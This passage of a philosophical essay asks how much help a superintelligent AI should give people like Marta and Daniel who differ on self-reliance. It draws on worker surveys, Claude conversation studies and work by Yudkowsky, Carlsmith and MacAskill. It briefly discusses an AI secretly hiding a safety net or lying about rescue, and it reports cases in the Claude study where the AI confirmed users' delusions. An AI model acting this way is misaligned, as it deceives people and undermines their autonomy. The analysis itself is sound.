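Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked American workers about AI directly. Between January and May 2025, they recruited people through two online work platforms and LinkedIn, and kept the answers of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. The survey covered 844 tasks, all of which can be done on a computer. Workers first talked aloud about their jobs and then rated only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, they said how worried they would be about losing their job to an AI and how much they enjoyed the work, leaving salary aside. They then answered the main question, which was how much they would want an AI to do the task if it could do it completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

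The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only 7.11% averaged 4 or higher, and only 6.16% averaged 2 or lower. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker there wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." The same person can want a lot of help with one part of a job and none with another, so an AI that asked Daniel only once how much help he wanted would learn very little.

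An average near 3 could mean that most workers want a moderate amount of help, but it could just as well mean that half want the AI to do everything and half want it to do nothing. To see how much depended on the task, Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. Only about 5% of the remaining variation was between tasks. The model estimated that tasks typically differed by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Individual answers typically fell about 1.1 points from its predictions, so two people who do the same task can easily disagree about whether they want the AI to do it.

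Some of the other 95% is probably careless answering, and some comes from one worker feeling differently about different tasks. The model doesn't estimate how much each worker tends to want automation in general, so it can't separate these from lasting differences between people. For a subset of 238 tasks, the share due to differences between tasks rose to about 40%, but a higher share was likely there because the researchers had picked those tasks partly for workers' agreement about them.

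The survey also introduced a Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person has to be involved when an AI works on a task:

- H1: the AI does the whole task on its own.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

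H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 was the most common only among editors. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts to rate the tasks. Workers chose the same level as the experts for 26.9% of tasks and a higher level for 47.5%. The researchers conclude that workers generally prefer more human agency than the technology requires.

This conclusion goes further than the question supports. Workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is about what works, not what they want. A bookkeeper who hates doing invoices but has seen an AI misread them should answer H4, near the self-reliant end of the scale, even though she wants help. Another who loves doing invoices but thinks an AI could manage them alone should answer H1, at the opposite end. Workers' wishes probably influence the answers too, since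 those who chose H3 or above could cite wanting control over the decisions involved as a reason. But the question about wanting automation is the better guide to what people want.

Even there, a worker may refuse help for reasons that have little to do with self-reliance. People wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed and tasks where they feared for their jobs, although both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22). In the spoken interviews, 28.0% expressed some fear or negative feeling about AI. Of these, 45.0% didn't trust it to be accurate or capable, 23.0% feared being replaced, and 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities, which included wanting to keep creative control and make their own decisions. That last group is less than 5% of everyone interviewed. The share who want to do things for themselves is probably higher, because the interviewers didn't ask about that, only about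 how people imagined using AI. Still, much of the resistance that workers volunteered was about unreliable AI and lost wages, and a reliable AI that provided for everyone would remove both worries.

### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Bets and surveys record what people choose before they have lived with the result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied people who were already getting help. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones. On a test set, over 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

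They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. This is narrower than losing self-reliance. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill, but they are disempowered only if they needed it to see the world accurately or live by their values. Marta could let the AI run her household without being disempowered in this sense, but the same arrangement might seriously disempower Daniel, because doing things himself is one of his values.

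A conversation usually doesn't reveal a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured its potential to lead to disempowerment. The most common severe form, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word and came back for the next line after each reply.

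Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. The researchers see a possible conflict between what pleases users now and what is good for them in the long run, but allow that people may have a lasting desire to defer. Marta could fairly complain if an AI treated her thumbs up as a sign of disempowerment.

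Approval was substantially lower where the conversation showed that someone had already acted against their own values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These cases are good evidence that people can welcome help and then wish they hadn't taken it. They don't reliably show how often that happens, because the researchers identified them partly by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected.

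Where the AI had led people into false beliefs, their approval stayed above average, and most of them kept those beliefs. A man who has ended his marriage because an AI confirmed an imaginary conspiracy may be very grateful to it, but his approval is almost no evidence of what he would want if he knew the truth.

Heavy reliance was a separate measure, covering people who have trouble functioning without the AI. In the severe cases, users asked it whether to shower or eat first, and some kept coming back after saying they meant to act independently. These users seem muddled in Yudkowsky's sense, since they want the help and also want to be people who don't need it. But Sharma and colleagues do not report ratings for reliance itself, and they studied single conversations rather than following people over time. So it is still unknown whether people who rely heavily on an AI are glad of it a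 year later, which is the question that matters most for Marta.

### Small offers and whole lives

The experiments and the survey are good evidence that people want different things, even when they are doing the same task or facing the same odds. It is harder to infer what they would want from a superintelligence, because more reflection might or might not remove the differences, and because people were accepting or refusing help with one thing while the rest of their lives stayed the same.

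When workers rated a task at least 3 for automation, the reason they chose most often, in 69.38% of cases, was that automating it would free up time for higher-value work. Under full provision, the AI could do that work too. A lawyer who wants a machine to sort her documents so that she can spend the afternoon in court may not want it to go to court for her. Full provision would also remove the worries about wages and unreliable software, so other people might want more help than they do now. We can't tell from the survey which effect would be stronger.

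Nearly all of this evidence concerns people's preferences for themselves. The student bet her own winnings, the worker rated her own tasks, and the Claude user rated his own conversation. No one asked them how much help others should get.

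## Whether reflection would remove the differences

Some of the people who refuse help today would change their minds if they knew more, and so would some of the people who accept it. Whether they would then agree depends on why they disagree now. Two people may have different beliefs about the facts, one of them may have reasoned badly, or they may want different things. An AI that acted on extrapolated volitions could correct mistakes about facts and reasoning, but it would need another way to deal with any disagreement that remained.

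### One dispute in three parts

Suppose the AI offers to guarantee food for every household in the valley where Marta and Daniel live. Anyone may go on farming, but nobody who stops will go hungry. Daniel opposes the guarantee because he thinks it would make people weak and unhappy. Marta thinks it would make them healthier and happier, and that they would lose nothing worth keeping.

Much of this dispute is about facts that nobody knows yet, because nobody has lived with help this reliable. If the AI could predict the next thirty years, it might find that people in the valley would be a little happier and much healthier, but that four in five of them would forget how to grow food. Daniel would then be wrong about happiness, and Marta would be wrong that nothing would be lost. Daniel would be mostly right about weakness if he meant that people would be unable to bring in a harvest. But if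 he meant that they would become the sort of people he looks down on, no prediction could show whether he was right.

They have also made errors of reasoning. Daniel's grandfather lived through two failed harvests and was the toughest man Daniel ever met, so Daniel concludes that hardship is good for people. But his grandfather's brother died in the winter after the second, and Daniel is judging hardship only by the people who survived it. Marta got nothing from twenty years of night shifts, so she concludes that nobody gets anything from hard work. But she worked in someone else's business, while Daniel works his own land. She also says that the offer can't affect Daniel because he can turn it down, but a bad winter feels different when he could fill his larder just by asking.

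Once they have corrected all this, Daniel admits that his family would probably be happier with the guarantee, but he still wants what they eat in December to depend on what he did in April. Marta fully understands this wish and doesn't share it. More information won't resolve their disagreement, because neither of them is missing any relevant facts.

Correcting mistakes can also create disagreement. For example, two farmers might both refuse the AI's help today, one because he thinks the machines will break down and the other because he wants to do the work himself. If both learn that the machines never break down, the first will accept the help and the second will still refuse. Similarly, if AI help were reliable and people no longer needed wages, many of the reluctant workers in the survey by Shao and colleagues might accept it, but some would still refuse because they object for other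 reasons.

### Why people's wishes might come together

Yudkowsky said his proposal would not force volitions to agree, but he gave several reasons to expect less disagreement than we see now. People guess differently about simple facts, solve problems badly, and act on impulses that would matter less to the people they wish they were. They also make decisions that they would not want an extrapolation of their volition to include.

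The last two of these reasons could reduce even the disagreement that remains between Marta and Daniel. Daniel may refuse help partly because he swore to his father at nineteen that he would never take charity, and he might not want that promise to govern his whole life. Marta may want everything provided partly because she is exhausted, and after six months of rest she would like a job. But they might equally approve of these influences. If Daniel is proud of having kept his promise, extrapolation will strengthen its influence on him.

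Yudkowsky also argued that if people became kinder as they grew into the people they wish they were, their wishes should become easier to combine. Hatreds tend to cancel out, he wrote, because each side wants the other to lose. His examples were the Israelis and Palestinians, the Catholics and Protestants of Belfast, and India and Pakistan. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, he wrote, loved everyone, so their wishes add up like the light waves in a laser.

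Becoming kinder could remove some external preferences about help. A man who wants Marta back on the night shift because he can't stand to see her comfortable would probably drop that wish if he became kinder. But kindness doesn't settle how much to help someone. Two mothers may both love their thirty-year-old sons and want them to have good lives, yet one pays her son's rent and the other refuses to because they disagree about what a good life is. Becoming kinder might make both of them more insistent.

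The philosopher Michael Smith made a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. That version of you would have all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent and justified whole. He also thought that people who argue about reasons are talking about the same thing, which assumes that fully rational people would all agree on what to do in any given situation. He found some support for this in history, since argument has led people to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery.

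Smith's convergence allows Marta and Daniel to live differently, because he counts people's tastes as part of their situation. Two rational people can agree that someone who likes wine should go to the wine bar and someone who likes beer should go to the pub. In the same way, everyone might agree that a person with Daniel's temperament should farm and a person with Marta's should rest. They would be agreeing on how to fit help to each person, which is more useful than agreeing on a single amount of help for everyone.

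Smith's argument concerns only what people assume when they talk about reasons, and that assumption could be false. He accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no reasons in his sense. Daniel and Marta could argue as if there were one right answer about guaranteed food even if none exists.

### Why they might stay apart

Smith's fully rational person has to know everything relevant, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Some theories hold that a life is good for you if you would choose it with full knowledge of what every life open to you is like. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), objected that one person might not be able to hold all this knowledge at once, because living one life can prevent you from appreciating another.

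Self-reliance is an unusually clear case of this problem. To know what his farm is worth to him, Daniel would need to know how it feels to bring in a harvest, afraid that his family will go hungry if he fails. He can't feel that fear while knowing a machine will rescue him. He would also need to know how it feels to have had everything provided since birth, which he can't find out while remembering forty years of farming. Sobel considered giving a person amnesia between lives, which would let Daniel experience each one properly. But when his memories came back, he would have to compare the two lives as someone who had lived both, and nobody who leads either life is in that position. Rosati added that someone able to take in so many lives might have changed so much that their wishes no longer had any authority over the original person.

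I think the argument proves less than it seems to, because people can make good choices without perfect knowledge.

Someone who has worked in both a hospital and a school can say which she preferred, even though each job affected how she saw the other. Marta doesn't need to experience every possible life to know that she wants to stop working night shifts. The difficulty of comparing lives matters most when the choice is close, or when it depends on what it is like to have no safety net.

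Even perfect knowledge might leave people with different values. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses imaginary people whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent. One of them doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, though he knows it will hurt and minds it like anyone else when Tuesday comes. Street argued that he need not be mistaken by his own standards, and that there are no standards independent of everyone's values by which he could be wrong.

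Daniel is much less strange than this. If someone can be coherent and well informed while not caring about Tuesdays, someone can surely be so while preferring a leaky roof he mended himself to a sound one that a machine put up. But Street's argument shows only that such people are possible, not that they are common. Humans have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history, which probably makes nearly all of us dislike hunger and pain, so we could reasonably expect wide agreement on preventing famine and much less on who should mend the roof.

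Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, found a related problem within a single person. He examined the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. This view would be easy to apply to a robot with the goal "maximize paperclips" written in one place in its program, because its designers could make it cleverer without changing the goal. But people's wishes, beliefs and habits are tangled together, with no goal stored separately, so the idealization has to form a set of values from them. Different ways of doing this might give the same person different values.

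One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should the altruist's idealized self read it? Another example is a bliss machine whose users come to think that time in it is the best thing in life. They may have discovered how good it is, or they may be addicted, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which is true.

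Full provision could work in the same way. Suppose the AI gives an imaginary Daniel ten years of it, and he comes to love it. The AI could conclude that Daniel has learned what provision is like, or that provision has turned him into someone else. The order of his experiences could matter too. He may find a life of provision empty if he farms for ten years first, but find farming a pointless chore if he starts with provision. The two versions of Daniel would then give the AI opposite instructions, even though each had spent ten years farming and ten years living with full provision.

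The AI therefore needs a way to choose between procedures, and Carlsmith sees problems with each of the obvious ways. The facts about the world don't determine how much weight to give vivid imagination or calm detachment. Daniel's present opinions about how to reflect may conflict, and relying on them to choose would put them beyond criticism. Asking which procedure he would choose if he were idealized is circular, like choosing a group's voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system.

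Carlsmith also offers some hope, because a person's idealized versions may disagree about a lot and still agree that some things would be a mistake, such as spending his life eating bricks. Very few versions of Daniel would want the AI to let him die of appendicitis or to force-feed him. The uncertainty is about the cases in between, such as whether the AI should replace a lost harvest, which are where Daniel most needs an answer.

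### When the reflection is itself a kind of help

Carlsmith concludes that your idealized selves can advise you but can't make you accept their values, so you still have to choose what sort of person to be. This should appeal to Daniel, because working out how to live is hard work and may be the work he would least like a machine to do for him.

Extrapolation also creates a difficulty here, because an AI that works out how much help Daniel would want has already helped him by doing some of his thinking. Most uses of extrapolation don't have this difficulty. When a friend works out that Fred wants the box with the diamond, Fred hasn't yet received a diamond. A self-reliant person may object to the AI doing this thinking even if it gets the answer right, just as someone who enjoys crosswords may object to a friend who fills in the correct words.

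Yudkowsky had some sympathy with this concern, since he wanted the AI to keep its reasoning to itself so that people would invent their own philosophies. He also wrote that he needed to make his own decisions so that someday he could grow up and vote. But an AI that keeps its reasoning to itself can still act on its conclusions. Suppose Daniel, left alone, would decide after fifteen years of thought that the AI should have taught his daughter. Even if the AI never explains its reasoning, teaching her now would mean acting on a conclusion he hasn't reached, and by the time he reaches it she will be twenty-one.

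The proposal takes account of people who object to being extrapolated. Yudkowsky wanted a person's volition to include only the desires that the person would want it to include. He also considered that people might not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. In that case, he wrote, the attempt would fail early and harmlessly. The AI would still have to predict people to learn that they didn't want it to, though most people could probably forgive being predicted once for that purpose.

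A bigger problem for Daniel is that the attempt ends only if enough people share his objection. If they don't, the AI goes on modelling him, partly because what his neighbours would come to want depends on what he would say to them. When deciding how to treat Daniel, it could set its model of him aside and go by what he tells it. That would protect him from unwanted guidance, but it would also leave him with his mistakes. If he refuses a vaccine because he has mixed it up with another one, the AI would have to let him, or first ask whether he would like to hear a relevant fact. Asking seems much better, because it still leaves the decision with him.

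The choice of procedure may also bias the answer. People who describe ideal reflection usually imagine plenty of time and no distractions. There, the imaginary Daniel has no cows to milk and no need to earn a living, so he is already living under something close to full provision while he decides whether he wants it. He might get used to it, or a thousand years of leisure might permanently put him off it. If the AI instead imagined him thinking for twenty minutes each evening after a day in the fields, that would bias the answer in some other way.

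Looking for agreement carries a similar risk. Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI adjust how far it extrapolates people until their wishes cohere, and to try doing the steps in two different orders. Suppose Daniel's friends agree with Marta's only after the AI has imagined them spending fifty years without farms. They may have seen that Marta was right, or they may have forgotten what they liked about farming. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the search small and have someone check the result, which limits this danger but doesn't remove it. A better test would extrapolate Daniel under several quite different conditions. If he wants the same thing in all of them, any bias in how the AI extrapolates him hardly matters. If he doesn't, the AI hasn't found out what he wants and should leave the decision to him.

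### How much convergence to expect

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, is the fullest recent discussion of whether people's values would converge. It describes two routes to a "mostly-great" future, meaning one that achieves most of the value it could have. In widespread convergence, most people with power come to an accurate view of what is good and are motivated to pursue it. In partial convergence, only a minority does so, perhaps as few as one person in a million, and that minority then bargains with everyone else.

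They think widespread convergence is unlikely, even if no disaster gets in the way. They write that partial convergence combined with trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but only under the right conditions. They don't give a probability for either. MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5% to 10% of what it could be, up from below 1% in an earlier book. This is an average over good and bad outcomes, not the probability that people will agree.

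One of their reasons is that people today agree mainly on things that are useful whatever you want, such as health and wealth. Marta and Daniel both want a healthy back, but she wants to go dancing and he wants to lift hay. Once an AI can give everyone a healthy back, people still have to decide what to do with it. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contains a similar example. Some people want the future to stay recognizably human, and others want humanity to give way to a worthy successor. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they might disagree deeply about what should happen next.

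Another reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start at the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling reflection as a random walk, in which each person's view drifts independently of everyone else's. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. At any moment, the expected distance between two views is √2 (about 1.4) times the expected distance of each from the starting point.

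Real reflection may not work like this model. A good argument pushes many people in the same direction, and people who talk to one another don't drift independently. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up farther together would limit how far apart they drift. The model is a useful warning that agreement now doesn't guarantee agreement later, but we can't use it to predict how far apart Marta and Daniel would end up.

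Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that the historical agreement that encouraged Smith will continue. Liberal values might have spread by accident, because of who industrialized first or who won the Second World War. Or they might have spread because they suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the pressure to adopt them could disappear once human labour has no economic value. The same could be true of respect for hard work. Communities that would starve without hard work have a strong reason to praise it, but Daniel's grandchildren might not see the point. Or they might value effort more once it was rare, as people now pay extra for handmade furniture.

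If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, people who reflect are more likely to agree about them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these people may not care about them. A life of effort could be better, and Marta could come to believe that and still stay in the hammock. If there are no such truths, people have less reason to arrive at the same view. Even two people who want to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest, and therefore about what to do with a galaxy.

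This pessimism applies only partly to help from an AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that small moral errors could lose most of the future's value, so they are looking for very precise agreement. Rough agreement would often be good enough for Marta and her friends. If some of them want the AI to do nine tenths of the housework and others want it to do eight tenths, any compromise will suit them all fairly well. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect many people to ignore what their more reflective selves would advise, perhaps because those selves seem alien. An AI that followed extrapolated volitions could act on the advice anyway, but the real Marta and Daniel may protest about what it does.

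### What trade could achieve

People who still disagree after reflection may be able to trade. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good society could have the Milky Way, while those who want as much total wellbeing as possible could have every other galaxy we can reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

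Trade works well here because the groups want different things. Some care about particular places, some want benefits sooner, and some are more willing to take risks. Daniel wants one valley with good soil and no machines, and most people have no special interest in that valley. He could give up his claim to a share of the AI's output elsewhere if everyone else agreed to keep the AI's machines out of the valley. Superintelligent negotiators could easily find deals like this and write contracts that nobody could break. Tomasik makes a related argument in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything.

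Sometimes the same resources can satisfy both sides. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom building a society that is both blissful and wise. Something similar might work on Daniel's farm. The AI could stay out of the fields but treat his daughter if she fell seriously ill. That would save her life, and the harvest would still be his own achievement. He might accept this if he wants to be responsible only for his harvest, but probably not if he wants to be responsible for everything.

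Trade works less well between people who want different things from the same resource. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two groups of farmers could have this problem if both wanted Daniel's valley to be self-reliant but one allowed tractors and the other only horses. Either group might find it easier to trade with Marta, who doesn't want the valley.

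Threats are a more serious danger. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. Someone who didn't care about Daniel's valley could likewise threaten to fill it with machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats, and bad things matter as much as good ones, the value of the future falls by only two percentage points. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, the future is worse than nothing, because the 1% outweighs the other 99%. A person who felt that strongly about machines would be very easy to blackmail.

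### Agreeing that each person should choose

Reflection might still lead Marta and Daniel to agree that each person should choose how much help to accept. That is much less demanding than agreeing on a level of help. Daniel could accept the rule without seeing the appeal of Marta's life, as long as he minds it less than he would mind having someone else decide about his own.

Commenters told Moorhouse and MacAskill that reflection would take them further than this, and that they would come to want other people to get what those people want, for its own sake. The two doubt this because everyone may have changed enormously by then. They compare the hope to a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be her best friend forever. That is a fair reason not to count on lasting affection, but people could let each other choose even if they were indifferent to one another.

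People may also be more willing to accept a widely endorsed process before they reflect than after, because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, nobody yet knows what they would want after reflection. Someone who could turn out like either Marta or Daniel has a good reason to protect both. That reason is weaker for people like Daniel himself, who already has a pretty good idea that he will still want the farm.

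Strong external preferences could block the agreement. The villager who thinks that a machine should rescue nobody may believe that rescued people become miserable, and the AI can show him that they don't. He may have reasoned that because his own hardships were good for him, they would be good for Marta, and he can come to see the mistake. But he may still think that people ought to depend on one another, and that every rescue by a machine makes the world worse, even if he never hears of it. In that case he will keep rejecting the rule, however long he reflects.

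Trade might not win him over either. If he cared mainly about his own village, Marta's friends could agree to keep the machines away from it. But if he minds the millionth rescue as much as the first, he would accept only a deal that greatly reduced the number of people the AI could help.

People who favour help can block the agreement too. Marta might be unable to accept that Daniel could die of an infection the AI could cure in an afternoon. Becoming a kinder person could make her even less willing to let him choose, although Yudkowsky hoped that kindness would bring people's wishes together.

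Under majority rule, such preferences can win even when the people who hold them have little use for what they want to forbid. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that most rich countries criminalize the distribution of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't value much but a minority values highly. Even so, people seem more likely to agree on letting each person choose than on a level of help.

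## An AI that improves the rules for everyone and then withdraws

Under global restraint, Marta and Daniel get the same limited help from the AI, whether or not either would have chosen it. Yudkowsky gave the clearest description of this arrangement in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), which lists his positions on AI without arguing for them. He wrote it late in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI might improve itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

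When Yudkowsky tries to imagine what a benevolent superintelligence ought to do, he pictures it setting up a world that works by better rules, then fading into the background, as silent as the laws of nature, and finally vanishing when people no longer need it. He calls himself strongly individualistic and says his most painful memories are of other people thinking they knew better and acting on his behalf. He also says psychologists know that people are happier when they steer their own lives, though he cites no research.

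Yudkowsky offers this picture only as a human guess, not as a design, and says he must not program it into an AI. As in the 2004 proposal, the AI would withdraw only if withdrawal were part of people's extrapolated volitions. Marta would probably imagine a future in which someone else works the night shift, and Yudkowsky's picture therefore has no more authority than hers.

### Two ways that help can go wrong

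Three weeks later, in *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky explained why he would want an AI to hold back. He described living by your own strength as seeing some of how your actions lead to consequences, and using that to steer your own future. A helper also steers your future, in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't steer it very precisely, so they leave plenty for you to do. Marta's mother could have paid for a training course, but a superintelligence might be able to arrange every job, friendship and illness of Marta's next forty years.

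Help that strong can stop a person's choices from affecting what happens to them. If the AI makes sure that Daniel's family has food no matter what he does, then planting in April has no effect on whether they eat in December.

Yudkowsky also worries that people who are sure that help will come may stop trying, even where trying would still make a difference. He compares them to children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still have things they could do but only weak reasons to do them. He notes that some of these children turn out fine, which he puts down partly to their genes.

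Either danger can occur without the other. Suppose the AI secretly intends to feed Daniel's family if the harvest fails. Daniel thinks he is on his own and works as hard as ever, but his work doesn't decide whether they eat. Now suppose the AI promises to feed them but doesn't intend to. Whether they eat now depends on his work, which he may not do because he trusts the promise.

An AI could keep people trying by hiding the safety net. Yudkowsky remarks that pretending you won't rescue anyone didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank, although a superintelligence might lie more convincingly. His main objection is that people want to steer their lives, not just believe that they do. In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked him whether two people with identical brain states could be having different amounts of "fun", Yudkowsky's word for what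 makes a life good. Yudkowsky said they could, because it matters whether the person you love is real or a puppet that feels nothing, even if you never find out. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will disagree and may see nothing wrong with a secret safety net. Daniel would probably side with Yudkowsky, because he wants to actually feed his family rather than just feel that he has.

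Another reader suggested that people evolved to resist being steered because almost everything that could steer our ancestors did so selfishly, and those who didn't resist ended up as slave labour. If that is right, someone who knew that the AI had no selfish motives might stop minding its help, or might not. People still like cake after learning that a taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce, so learning where a wish came from doesn't tell us whether people would keep it on reflection.

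### Why a larger gift can interfere less

Yudkowsky illustrates the first danger with money. Suppose an AI's goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing.

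Which view is right depends on the AI's policy as well as the size of its gift. Sensitivity to effort is the difference, under a given policy, between what you end up with if you try and if you don't. The table compares three policies for someone who would earn $999,750 by working and nothing otherwise.

| The AI's policy | Total if you work | Total if you don't | Sensitivity to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
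| Gives you $250 whatever you do | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Someone who works receives the same $250 under the first two policies, and can't tell which one applied if they never learn the policy. Without working, they would have had almost nothing under the first policy and the million under the second. The third policy gives them 4,000 times as much as the first, yet every dollar they earn still makes them a dollar richer. Yudkowsky's character who defends the second view says an AI following the third policy would help you more but constrain your destiny less.

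Generous help and self-reliance can therefore coexist, as long as the help doesn't shrink when people try harder. Many policies take back part of the help as people earn more. If the AI gave you $1,000,000 but took back 50 cents for every dollar you earned, you would have $1,499,875 if you worked and $1,000,000 if you didn't, so your effort would count for half as much. Help can also make effort count for more. If the AI doubled whatever you earned, you would have $1,999,500 if you worked and nothing if you didn't. Better soil would do something like this for Daniel, since it would double what he gets for a day's planting and give him nothing for a day in bed.

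Yudkowsky also presents a sceptic who finds the preference for the larger gift alarming. An AI that wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750 might also give you $1,000,000, and the defender of self-reliance would object to that gift but not to a flat gift of the same amount. The sceptic asks how an AI is supposed to help someone who cares about the details of its reasoning. Yudkowsky answers that people sometimes care how they reach an outcome. He cares who runs his life, though he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer.

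One reader of the essay gave the simpler answer that you only need to care what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. The AI with the exact target would have given the full $1,999,750 to someone who did nothing, so effort makes no difference to the outcome. You can object to that policy without caring how the AI thinks.

A different reader denied that the top-up makes your choices pointless. If you work, the AI gives you a pittance and you earn a fortune, and if you don't, it gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. Those are very different lives, and you choose between them. The reader has a point, because effort can affect some outcomes and not others. Under the top-up, Daniel's bank balance doesn't depend on his work, but his skills, his bad back and his friendships with other farmers still do. If he farms for the sake of the skills, the top-up does him little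 harm.

For the same reason, the flat million is less reassuring than it looks in the table. Daniel could bank it and still get richer with every crop he sold, but his children would eat whether or not he planted anything. If he wants to be responsible for feeding them, the AI should give him something else, such as free medicine.

The flat million also doesn't prevent the second danger. A dollar is worth less to you when you already have a million, so you may stop working even though work pays as much as before. One of Yudkowsky's readers expected to lose all motivation to work if the AI offered an easier life than living independently. Yudkowsky considers changing people so that they don't relax when they feel safe, but he would rather try changing their surroundings first, because changing minds is riskier.

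Losing this motivation may not always matter. If Marta gladly stops working because she has enough, nothing seems to have gone wrong. The loss matters much more to people who want to keep going but can't make themselves do it. Even they may not want the pressure all the time. The reader who expected to lose motivation also wanted to be able to leave the "game" now and then to rest somewhere easier.

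### Rules that make no exceptions

Yudkowsky thinks people will pray to anything that resembles a god. If the AI sometimes rescued farmers, Daniel's neighbours might spend their evenings trying to persuade it instead of mending the drainage. But people learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes accordingly, rather than asking it to make exceptions. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that an AI could give the world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use, and otherwise leave people alone. He treats this as a minimum standard, so anyone who prefers a different kind of help should show that it is at least as good.

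He got the idea from the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. The principle makes the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and plan their lives, though he had first assumed it was about respecting the past. Readers pointed out that the economist Friedrich Hayek had made the same argument for predictable law. One of them applied it to welfare, preferring fixed payments, such as a set sum each week for a set number of weeks, to having an official decide what would be good for each claimant.

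A predictable rule can still discourage effort, though. "Everyone gets topped up to $1,000,000" is stable and easy to understand, but it makes earning money pointless for anyone who would earn less than that. Gravity also doesn't adapt to what individuals need, a feature that Yudkowsky mentions only briefly but that matters more than predictability. An unconditional income, which another reader proposed, has this feature because it is the same whether you work or not.

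Rules like this can be hard on people who need more than others. The AI could reduce the problem by compensating people for bad luck, regardless of their effort. Suppose it pays every farmer in the valley $10,000 in any dry year, when a farmer who works grows $8,000 worth of food. He ends up with $18,000 and his idle neighbour with $10,000, so working is still worth the full $8,000. But this rule gives nothing to a farmer who breaks his leg in a wet year. The AI could add a rule for broken legs and another for sick children, but each addition would make the rules harder to learn.

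Yudkowsky thinks that modern legal systems already fail badly here, because nobody can know all the law that applies to them. In the comments, he suggested that the whole law should be short enough for one person to read in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Some readers doubted that this could work. One argued that the law can't be both unambiguous and understandable to an ordinary person, because the first takes complicated language and the second takes simple language.

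A reader raised the more serious objection that the rules people want are unlike gravity. Gravity is simple at the level of physics, while a rule against murder concerns something very complicated. "Knives can't cut people" is a simple rule, but it would stop surgeons from operating. "Knives can't cut people except to help them" would let surgeons work, but something would have to judge what counts as helping. The reader concluded that the rules might need an intelligence to apply them. People would then live under an alien mind, and it might be better for that mind to seem like a person, since people are good at predicting one another.

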